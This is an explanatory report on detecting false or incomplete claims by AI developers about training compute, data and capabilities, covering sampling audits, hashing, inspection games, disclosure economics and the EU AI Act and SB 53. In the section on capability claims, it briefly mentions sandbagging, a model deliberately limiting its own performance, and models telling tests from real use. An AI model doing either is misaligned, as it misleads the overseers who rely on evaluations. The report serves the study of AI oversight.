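# Detecting misconduct by AI developers: how claims about training, compute, data and capabilities can be checked

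## What can an AI developer misreport, and what would count as catching it?

Companies that build large AI models tell customers, investors and governments how much computing power they used, what data the models learned from and what the models can do. Some of these statements are voluntary, but the law now requires others. Outsiders mostly cannot confirm them because the company holds the chips, data and models. Detecting misconduct by AI developers means finding that such a statement is false or omits something the developer had a duty to declare. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses "verification" for the ability to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. Researchers have borrowed from financial auditing, cryptography and arms control to build that ability.

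The developer makes a claim and the auditor checks it. Much of the technical literature calls them "Prover" and "Verifier". An auditor may be a hired firm, a regulator, an inspector from a rival state or a researcher with an ordinary user account.

### How a model is made, and what the work leaves behind

A large model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is one continuous process of using data to adjust the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages, which leave different traces.

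Developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter the training data. This leaves datasets, filtering code and, if anyone kept them, records of where each item came from. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process the data and adjust the model's weights for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of this job by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A job this large uses a lot of electricity and fills a building, so it leaves more evidence outside the company's files than any other stage.

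Post-training then prepares the raw model for use. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on narrower examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. These steps need less computing power than pre-training but account for a growing share of recent improvement, so an auditor who watches only for the largest computing jobs can miss a step that changed the model substantially. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with filters and tools, and keeps updating it after release.

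*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an investigator would want: data, weights, settings, training logs, usage logs and the contents of chip memory. The contents of chip memory disappear almost immediately, and operators rarely save them. The evidence that lasts may be the hardest for an outsider to get.

Most proposed checks use checkpoints, hashes or both. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run, and developers save them routinely (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). The checkpoints, data, code and settings together make up a training record (or "training transcript"). An auditor who has this record can re-run part of the training to see whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next. Developers can forge such records. In the crudest forgery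 that Choi and colleagues mention, the developer claims that the run started from the finished weights, so the record doesn't have to show how training produced them.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly build a second file that matches it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into AI chips should copy the weights in a chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of each copy. Months later, an inspector reads the hash and asks the developer for the matching file. Until then, the inspector has held nothing worth stealing. A developer can still hash a false record, but it can no longer change that record undetected after learning which part the inspector wants to see.

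### The kinds of false claim

The hardest case is a training run that the developer never declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from checking declared work. The developer may hide the run among other jobs in a known data centre, or carry it out in one the auditor does not know exists. Either way, there is no declaration to check, so the auditor has to look for chips, hours or electricity that the declared work does not explain.

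A developer can also declare a run but misreport its compute. Understating the compute may put a model below the threshold at which a rule applies. Overstating it can hide other use of the chips, because the auditor stops asking about chip time that the developer has attributed to a declared run.

Concealed data use has already led to public disputes. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had trained their own models on over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, obtained through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Reddit alleges in a lawsuit that Anthropic accessed Reddit's servers more than 100,000 times after saying publicly that it had stopped in July 2024, according to Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'*. Anthropic's allegation concerns covert use, while Reddit's, if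 correct, means that Anthropic made a false public statement.

Claims about capability can be too high or too low. Scores are too high when the training data contained the test questions (contamination). They are too low when the tester made little effort to draw out the model's best performance (weak elicitation), or when the developer or the model itself deliberately limits that performance (sandbagging). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a developer may report a misleadingly low score in good faith.

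The model that passed a test may not be the one customers use, even if nobody lied. Providers update models without announcing it and may route requests among several. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proving which version produced an answer as one of the field's open problems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them stop holding.

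### Lies, mistakes and secrets

A developer can make an untrue statement without lying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* observes that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify even for the people who built them. Hardware noise also prevents two runs with the same data and settings from ending in exactly the same weights, so an auditor who repeats the training from an honest record will still see some mismatch.

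Ambiguous claims are also hard to check. If a developer reports 10^25 FLOP for a model, the number might cover pre-training alone, or it might include fine-tuning, abandoned attempts and the computation that another model used to generate training data. Two honest engineers could report quite different figures for the same model. Until someone defines which operations count, an auditor can report a discrepancy but can hardly call it a violation.

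Withholding information differs from misreporting it, because a developer that declines to publish its list of data sources has claimed nothing false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues think many details relevant to safety and security should stay confidential. But once a developer has agreed to a check, withholding information can count against it. Shavit compares this to financial audits, in which refusal to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could define obstruction as a procedural violation, so that the auditor need not prove what lay behind it.

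"Catching" a developer can therefore mean several things. At a minimum, the auditor shows that the declared facts cannot all be true, for example because a site used a third more electricity than the declared work would need. The auditor needs more evidence to establish what the extra electricity was used for, and still more, usually emails or witnesses, to show that someone knew about that use and concealed it.

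### What an auditor can reach

With black-box access, an auditor can only use the public product, typing in questions and reading the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. But it gives little basis for other conclusions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that safeguards in the released product can obscure what the model is capable of, and that query limits may leave the evaluator without statistically significant results.

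An auditor with access to the weights, usually called white-box access, can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues treat access to training data as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it in white-box access, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase "white-box audit" alone whether anyone looked at the data.

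Internal records and staff are a third source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues' list includes logs of how a company allocated its chips, checkpoint histories, board minutes, signed management statements and interviews with employees. An auditor can check claims about compute or data against this material, which is also more likely than any other source to contain evidence of intent. But the company wrote the records, and interviews may reveal little if only a few loyal employees know the truth.

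Physical access to the data centre partly addresses that worry. An inspector can count chips and read serial numbers. In schemes that Baker and colleagues examine, the inspector can also attach power meters or devices that record traffic between chips. Much of this equipment still needs to be built or seriously tested. It also gives only a coarse picture because, as Shavit notes, training a harmful model requires the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data.

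### Detection and false alarms

A check can be measured by its detection rate, the share of real violations it catches, and its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Choi and colleagues include both in their definition of a proof of training data, a procedure a developer uses to convince an auditor of which data produced a model. The auditor must accept a true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. These goals conflict, because an auditor who re-runs part of the training and tolerates only a tiny mismatch will catch more forgeries but also accuse more honest developers.

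The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, the proportion of reports that are false. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 reports, 20 are false, and the check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest reports | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All reports | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, point to a false report. If half the reports were false, about 95% of the alarms from the same check would be correct. Nobody knows what share of AI developers' reports are false, which is a good reason to treat a single alarm as grounds for a closer look.

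A lack of alarms needs similarly careful interpretation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current feeding a chip can show that the chip is doing declared work. The check relied on a reference set of declared workloads and succeeded when that set was complete. When a workload was missing, the check could fail unnoticed, because the monitor with the incomplete set raised no more alarms on declared work than the one with the complete set. The experiment used one small model on one chip, but it gives auditors a reason to test a monitor on cases with known answers, including honest work that is new to it, before they rely on its lack of alarms.

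### How many records to check

Choi and colleagues calculate that a government that re-ran everything would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Auditors therefore have to sample, and the numbers are more favorable than one might expect.

Suppose a fraction f of a developer's records is false and the auditor picks records at random. One pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, k of them all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

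P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic in and out of a data centre. In its example, 0.1% of records are false and the auditor checks 3,200 records. The chance that every checked record is true is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,200 times, or about 0.04, so the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. The total number of records does not enter the formula, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

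The formula assumes that the developer fixed its records before the draw, which the hashes are meant to ensure, and that the auditor recognises every false record it checks. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the 96% chance of detection falls to about 80%. False alarms also accumulate. If checks wrongly flag one honest record in a thousand, 3,200 checks of an honest developer have a 96% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A quick test used on many records therefore needs a slower, more reliable test to check the records it flags.

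Sampling records usually misses rare falsehoods. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, even if it describes the one dataset that mattered. Sampling records also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared, because that run has no records in the pool. Shavit proposes sampling chips instead, from a list that auditors compile by tracking the chip supply chain, until an inspector is likely to have checked at least one chip used in the run.

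### When a developer would cheat

A 96% chance of being caught deters a developer only if it minds being caught, and most of these schemes assume that it does. The assumption comes from cryptography, where researchers had planned either for participants who follow the rules but snoop or for participants who will do anything. Defences against the first were too weak for many purposes, and defences against the second were too inefficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a type in between, the covert adversary, who will break any rule but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described much of commercial and political life. Their "deterrence factor", ε, is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. Both Shavit and Choi et al. apply the idea to AI, assuming that a developer will lie about its training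 only if it expects to look compliant.

Auditors can therefore use imperfect checks, but how imperfect depends on the stakes. Aumann and Lindell say that cheats weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit and may accept it if the benefit is large enough. Let G be the developer's gain from cheating, L its loss if caught, and ε the probability that the auditor catches it. If being caught also wipes out the gain, the developer gains on average by cheating as long as (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, so the auditor needs ε to exceed G/(G + L). If the gain is three times the loss, ε must exceed 75%. The relevant ε is the one for the least guarded way to cheat, because a developer that calculates like this will look for it.

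If the developer keeps the gain even after being caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than εL, and with the same stakes no detection rate is high enough to deter it. Aumann and Lindell compare this to a bank robber who may keep the money. A finished model is close to that case because, as Shavit concedes, its weights can be copied undetectably from then on. Shavit's scheme does let an auditor lower the threshold and inspect chips on a rolling basis to catch a forbidden training run before it ends.

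## Why would a developer misreport, and why would an honest one pay to be checked?

Economists often treat law-breaking as a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when it offers more, on average, than the best other use of the same time and resources. On this view offenders may want the same things as everyone else, but they face different costs and benefits. The same reasoning lay behind the earlier conditions for a developer to cheat. They reduce to one if any gain that the developer has to give up counts as part of its loss. Misreporting then pays when

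G > p × T,

where G is the gain, p is the probability of detection and T is the total loss on detection, including fines and lost business.

### When misreporting pays

Suppose a developer can gain $200 million by understating a model's training compute, because the lower figure spares it months of required testing. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation under California's SB 53, the developer still comes out $199 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught.

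Suppose detection also drives away customers worth $299 million in profit, and a regulator might suspend the company's permission to operate, which would cost it another $1.7 billion. All these figures are hypothetical.

| Loss on detection | Total loss | Average result of lying if p is 20% | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $1 million | +$199.8 million | No p is enough |
| Fine and customers | $300 million | +$140 million | Above 67% |
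| Fine, customers and permission to operate | $2 billion | −$200 million | Above 10% |

The larger losses depend on people other than the auditor. Customers leave only if they hear about the finding, so if the audit report is confidential, the developer may lose nothing beyond the fine. The regulator must also be willing to suspend the developer, and a government that relies on the developer's models may hesitate to do so.

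Becker's p is the probability of conviction, which can be much lower than the probability of discovery. If audits find half of all false reports and the regulator proves its case in 40% of those, p is 20%. In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling T. Becker says people with judicial experience commonly think the probability matters more than the punishment, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. A simpler reason to care about p for companies is that they can't lose more than they have, so beyond some point a bigger fine adds no deterrence.

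### Why auditors and developers keep each other guessing

The formula takes p as given, but an auditor decides how often to inspect partly based on how developers behave. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version before criticising it. In that version, an inspection costs k and the inspector earns a reward r, larger than k, for catching a violation. If the auditor always inspected, the developer would always report honestly. The auditor would then be paying for inspections that never found anything, so it would stop. The developer would then start to misreport, and inspections would be worth the money again.

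In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The auditor inspects a share G/T of reports, where G is the developer's gain from lying and T is its total loss if caught, so the developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth. The developer misreports a share k/r of the time, where k is the cost of an inspection and r is the value to the auditor of catching a false report, so the auditor does equally well by inspecting or not. If G is $200 million and T is $2 billion, the auditor inspects 10% of reports. If k is $2 million and r is $40 million, the developer misreports 5% of the time.

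The penalty has no effect on that 5%. If T doubles to $4 billion, the auditor inspects half as often and the developer misreports as often as before. Halving the cost of an inspection, however, halves the misreporting. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) considers inspections that catch a violation only with some probability. If that probability is one half in the example above, the auditor must inspect 20% of reports to deter as much as before. Inspecting a false report now earns the auditor the reward only half the time, so misreporting rises to 10%. On this analysis, spending money on cheaper and more accurate inspections does more good than raising the fine.

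Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the part about fines. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, so a strategy could die out by chance. High penalties suppressed crime well, and penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also worked, but those in between did worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start. A few AI companies with legal departments are not much like a population of imitators, so I would not set a fine by either model. Both are more useful as a warning that raising penalties may change less than a legislator expects.

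In the standard game, the auditor has little reason to inspect once everyone seems honest. A regulator can escape the cycle by committing in advance to keep inspecting. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a period. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random strategy, the other side obeys the law as long as inspections remain. In the example with perfect inspections, a rule requiring the auditor to check a random 11% of reports, however clean the earlier results, would make honesty the better choice every time. But a developer can count visits, so the auditor needs to save some until the period ends.

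### What an honest developer cannot say

Penalties may deter a dishonest developer from misreporting, but they give an honest one no reason to volunteer for inspection. George Akerlof's paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), provides one. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale.

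The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose hospitals would pay $100,000 a year for a model that meets its developer's safety claims and $40,000 for one that does not. If half the models meet their claims and a hospital cannot tell which ones do, it offers the average, $70,000. If careful testing raises the cost of supplying the better model to $80,000, its developer either leaves the market or stops testing. Hospitals then expect only the worse models and offer $40,000.

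In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect that consumers will struggle to evaluate complex AI models directly, as they do with aviation software, and so cannot adjust what they pay to the risk. Consumers could wait to see which products fail, but they would then suffer the harm from those failures.

A careful developer and a careless one can both tell hospitals that their models are safe. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can believe when the speaker knows the truth, the listener cannot check it, and lying carries no direct penalty. They found that it depends on how far apart the speaker's and listener's interests are.

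Crawford and Sobel's best-known example can be applied to a developer reporting a model's capability to buyers. The capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the buyers' rating and the rating that side wants. Suppose the developer wants buyers to rate every model 0.1 too high. Buyers cannot take an exact score at face value, because the developer would inflate it. The most it can credibly tell them is whether the model is below or above 0.3. Buyers who hear "below" estimate 0.15, and buyers who hear "above" estimate 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it is indifferent between the messages. Developers with weaker models prefer "below" and those with stronger ones prefer "above", so both messages are honest. If the developer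 wants a rating 0.25 or more above the truth, buyers cannot believe anything it says.

A developer may have reason to understate a model's capability as well as to overstate it. Customers and investors reward high capability, and impressing them matters especially to a company about to sell shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. But if a regulator attaches duties to models above some threshold of compute or dangerous capability, the same company has reason to report a low figure. An auditor should therefore consider a claim's intended audience before deciding what to look for. Contamination is more likely in a benchmark score on a sales page, while sandbagging is more likely in a filing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

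Comparing what a developer tells investors with what it tells regulators is an easy check. A developer that tells investors about its largest training run ever, but tells a regulator that the resulting model falls below last year's threshold, needs to explain how both can be true. It isn't always obvious whether a developer gains more by overstating or understating a model's capabilities, though, because a developer that warns its model is dangerous also advertises the model's power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype for its warnings.

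### Proof, and what silence means

A developer that can prove its claims is in a much better position than one that can only assert them. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If proof is free and buyers know the seller has it, the seller tends to disclose it, because buyers would take silence as a bad sign.

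Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and buyers assume that any silent developer has the average score of the silent group. If nobody discloses, that average is 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or higher gains by proving its score. The average among the rest drops to 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 disclose too. That lowers the average to 2, so the developer with a 3 discloses, and then the one with a 2 does. Only the developer with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

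This works less well if proof is expensive. If it costs the equivalent of two points, the process stops when only the developers scoring 1 to 5 are left. Their average score is 3. The developer with a 5 would also be left with 3 after paying for proof, so it gains nothing by proving its score. If it stays silent, buyers can't tell it from the developer with a 1. The developers in the middle therefore have the most to gain from cheaper checks.

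*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) warns that even developers who want to substantiate their claims may have no way to do so. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. Its examples of what developers might say include a promise to follow a specified data-use protocol, which an auditor could test, and a promise to act in line with society's interests, which is far too vague to test.

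Something like unravelling may have begun in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November the evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

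*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes this kind of imitation to competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. That would be a reason to pay for checks even if customers never read the results. But Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A leading company can also propose the kind of check it expects to pass. And a dishonest developer can promise to admit evaluators as easily as an honest one, so the promise is not evidence of honesty until the evaluators can report what they find.

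### Affording caution in a race

Competitors are another audience for a developer's claims. A company that spends months on safety tests may lose its market to one that skips them. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful. They describe the choice with a table of payoffs, which is easier to follow with hypothetical numbers.

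| Developer's payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 10 | −5 |
| Developer cuts corners | 12 | 0 |

The developer does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does. Even if it trusted the rival to be cautious, it would still cut corners, because it would get 12 by doing so and 10 by being cautious too.

Now suppose each company has a 50% chance of detecting that the other is cutting corners, early enough to drop its own caution and leave both with 0. On average, cutting corners against a cautious rival is then worth 6, and caution against a rival that cuts corners is worth −2.5. If the developer thinks its rival will be cautious with probability t, caution is worth 10t − 2.5(1 − t) and cutting corners is worth 6t. Caution is the better choice once t exceeds about 38%, so the developer can choose it without a perfect test or certainty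 about its rival.

Askell and colleagues say that AI companies are more likely to cooperate when, among other things, they trust each other, would lose little if a rival did not reciprocate, and would gain little by exploiting a rival that did. They argue that openness about how a company develops AI can improve all three conditions. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues (2020) include competitors among those who need to verify a developer's claims, and warn that unverifiable claims could worsen a race to the bottom.

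More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company with that policy needs to know what its competitor actually did, because a false rumour could lead it to drop safeguards. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators in place, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

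Askell and colleagues' argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they concede that companies entering a market later sometimes do better. Detection also has to come in time. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finds that verification becomes less effective as the states come to believe AGI is near, because little time remains to punish cheating.

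Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can agree to inspect one another. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that US courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence for restricting competition. Government backing may also make self-regulation more effective. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

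### Why an honest developer may still refuse

An inspector who can confirm a developer's claim may also learn a great deal else. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is central to why states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though they could save enormous sums by doing so. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. A workable agreement needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but does not give the monitoring side too great a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

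Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would exploit them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. This counts against treating a developer's refusal as a sign of guilt, as Shavit does by analogy with financial audits. It also undermines the unravelling argument, since buyers can infer bad news from silence only if a good developer would lose nothing by speaking.

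An honest developer may refuse a check that could leak its weights, code or data to a competitor. Suppose the check would bring in $50 million in new business and cost $5 million in fees and staff time, for a gain of $45 million. If the developer values its secrets at $2 billion and thinks the inspection has a 5% chance of leaking them, its expected loss is $100 million, so it refuses. If it thought the chance was 1%, the expected loss would be $20 million and it would accept.

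Much of the technical work on verification is meant to achieve that reduction. Hashes let a developer commit to its records without handing them over. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share directly. RAND's researchers recommend confidential computing and trusted hardware, which are meant to let one side check a computation without seeing the data inside it.

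I find this reply fairly convincing for commercial audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. The reply is weaker for rival states, where each side may suspect that the inspectors are spies or that the other side has tampered with the trusted hardware. RAND's researchers conclude that the rival with more to lose from transparency determines whether restraint is feasible, so a method that satisfies only the more open country achieves little.

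States have sometimes avoided the problem by limiting only what they could observe without permission. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of capital ships (the largest warships), which governments could reliably monitor through espionage. Large data centres may be the closest equivalent in AI because they are harder to hide than code or data.

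## What does self-reporting establish, and where does it fail?

For years, AI companies chose what to publish about how they train and test their models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, now require some reports and penalise certain false ones.

### What the European Union requires

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP knows this before the run starts, so it cannot wait until the model is finished to give notice.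 It may argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument.

Article 53 requires providers, except those of most open-source models without systemic risk, to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture and size, the training process, where the data came from and how the provider selected it, and the computing power and energy used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its test methods and results. An auditor could not re-run any training from this file, because it describes the data but does not include it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sees the file only if it asks for it.

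The public sees much less. Providers must publish what the Commission calls a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's template asks a large developer that scraped the web to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. The owner of a small website could therefore read a truthful summary and still not know whether the developer had used the site's pages.

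These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also order corrective measures or restrict the model's sale in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

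The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office needed no special access to see that a summary was missing, but detecting an omission in a published summary is much harder. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know what a summary omits.

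### What California requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. When large developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

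Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The state keeps these summaries confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

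The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement does not count as either false or misleading if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement can still break the law.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for it. A watchdog that spots a false statement can complain but cannot sue the developer under SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million in earlier drafts and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

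| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations, plus revenue above $500 million |
| Training compute figure | To the AI Office on request | Not required |
| Training data | Details to the AI Office on request, summary to the public | Not required |
| Results of risk assessments | To the AI Office on request, for models with systemic risk | Summary to the public |
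| Who enforces | European Commission | Attorney General, through the courts |

SB 53 does little about false claims on compute or data. A company that exaggerated its model's coding ability would breach the law's ban on false statements only if the exaggeration misled people about catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer-protection and securities law would have to cover these other claims.

Under both laws, the developer calculates the compute total that determines whether the strictest rules apply. A company that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations can escape SB 53 by leaving a sixth of them out of its total. A regulator that accepts the false total has no reason to ask for anything else, so the company also avoids the disclosures that would have followed. Whether an auditor could notice the omission depends on methods for checking compute figures.

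### How much of what developers publish can anyone check?

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used a six-field reproducibility rubric to assess whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer had released with each claim. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable, though the others may still be true. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 13% and 33%, even if the claims had been drawn at random.

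The most common failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. An incomplete description might, for example, omit how many attempts the model had at each problem, which can change the score greatly. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. It scores about 60% with one attempt per problem, but about 99% (1 − 0.4^5) with five if one success is enough. A developer could truthfully publish either number, and a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell whether the model is better than a rival that scored 80%.

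Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample of 412 claims and an easier test, a three-point scale of how well each claim was supported. It found that 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no real support, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The sample mixed model cards (the documentation published alongside a model) with reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project, so the results do not reflect developers' honesty or care alone. But the weak support for safety claims is consistent with the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which argues that reproducibility is poorest where a false claim would do most harm.

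Developers often publish no claim to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens to models after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not rule out contamination in any company's test results.

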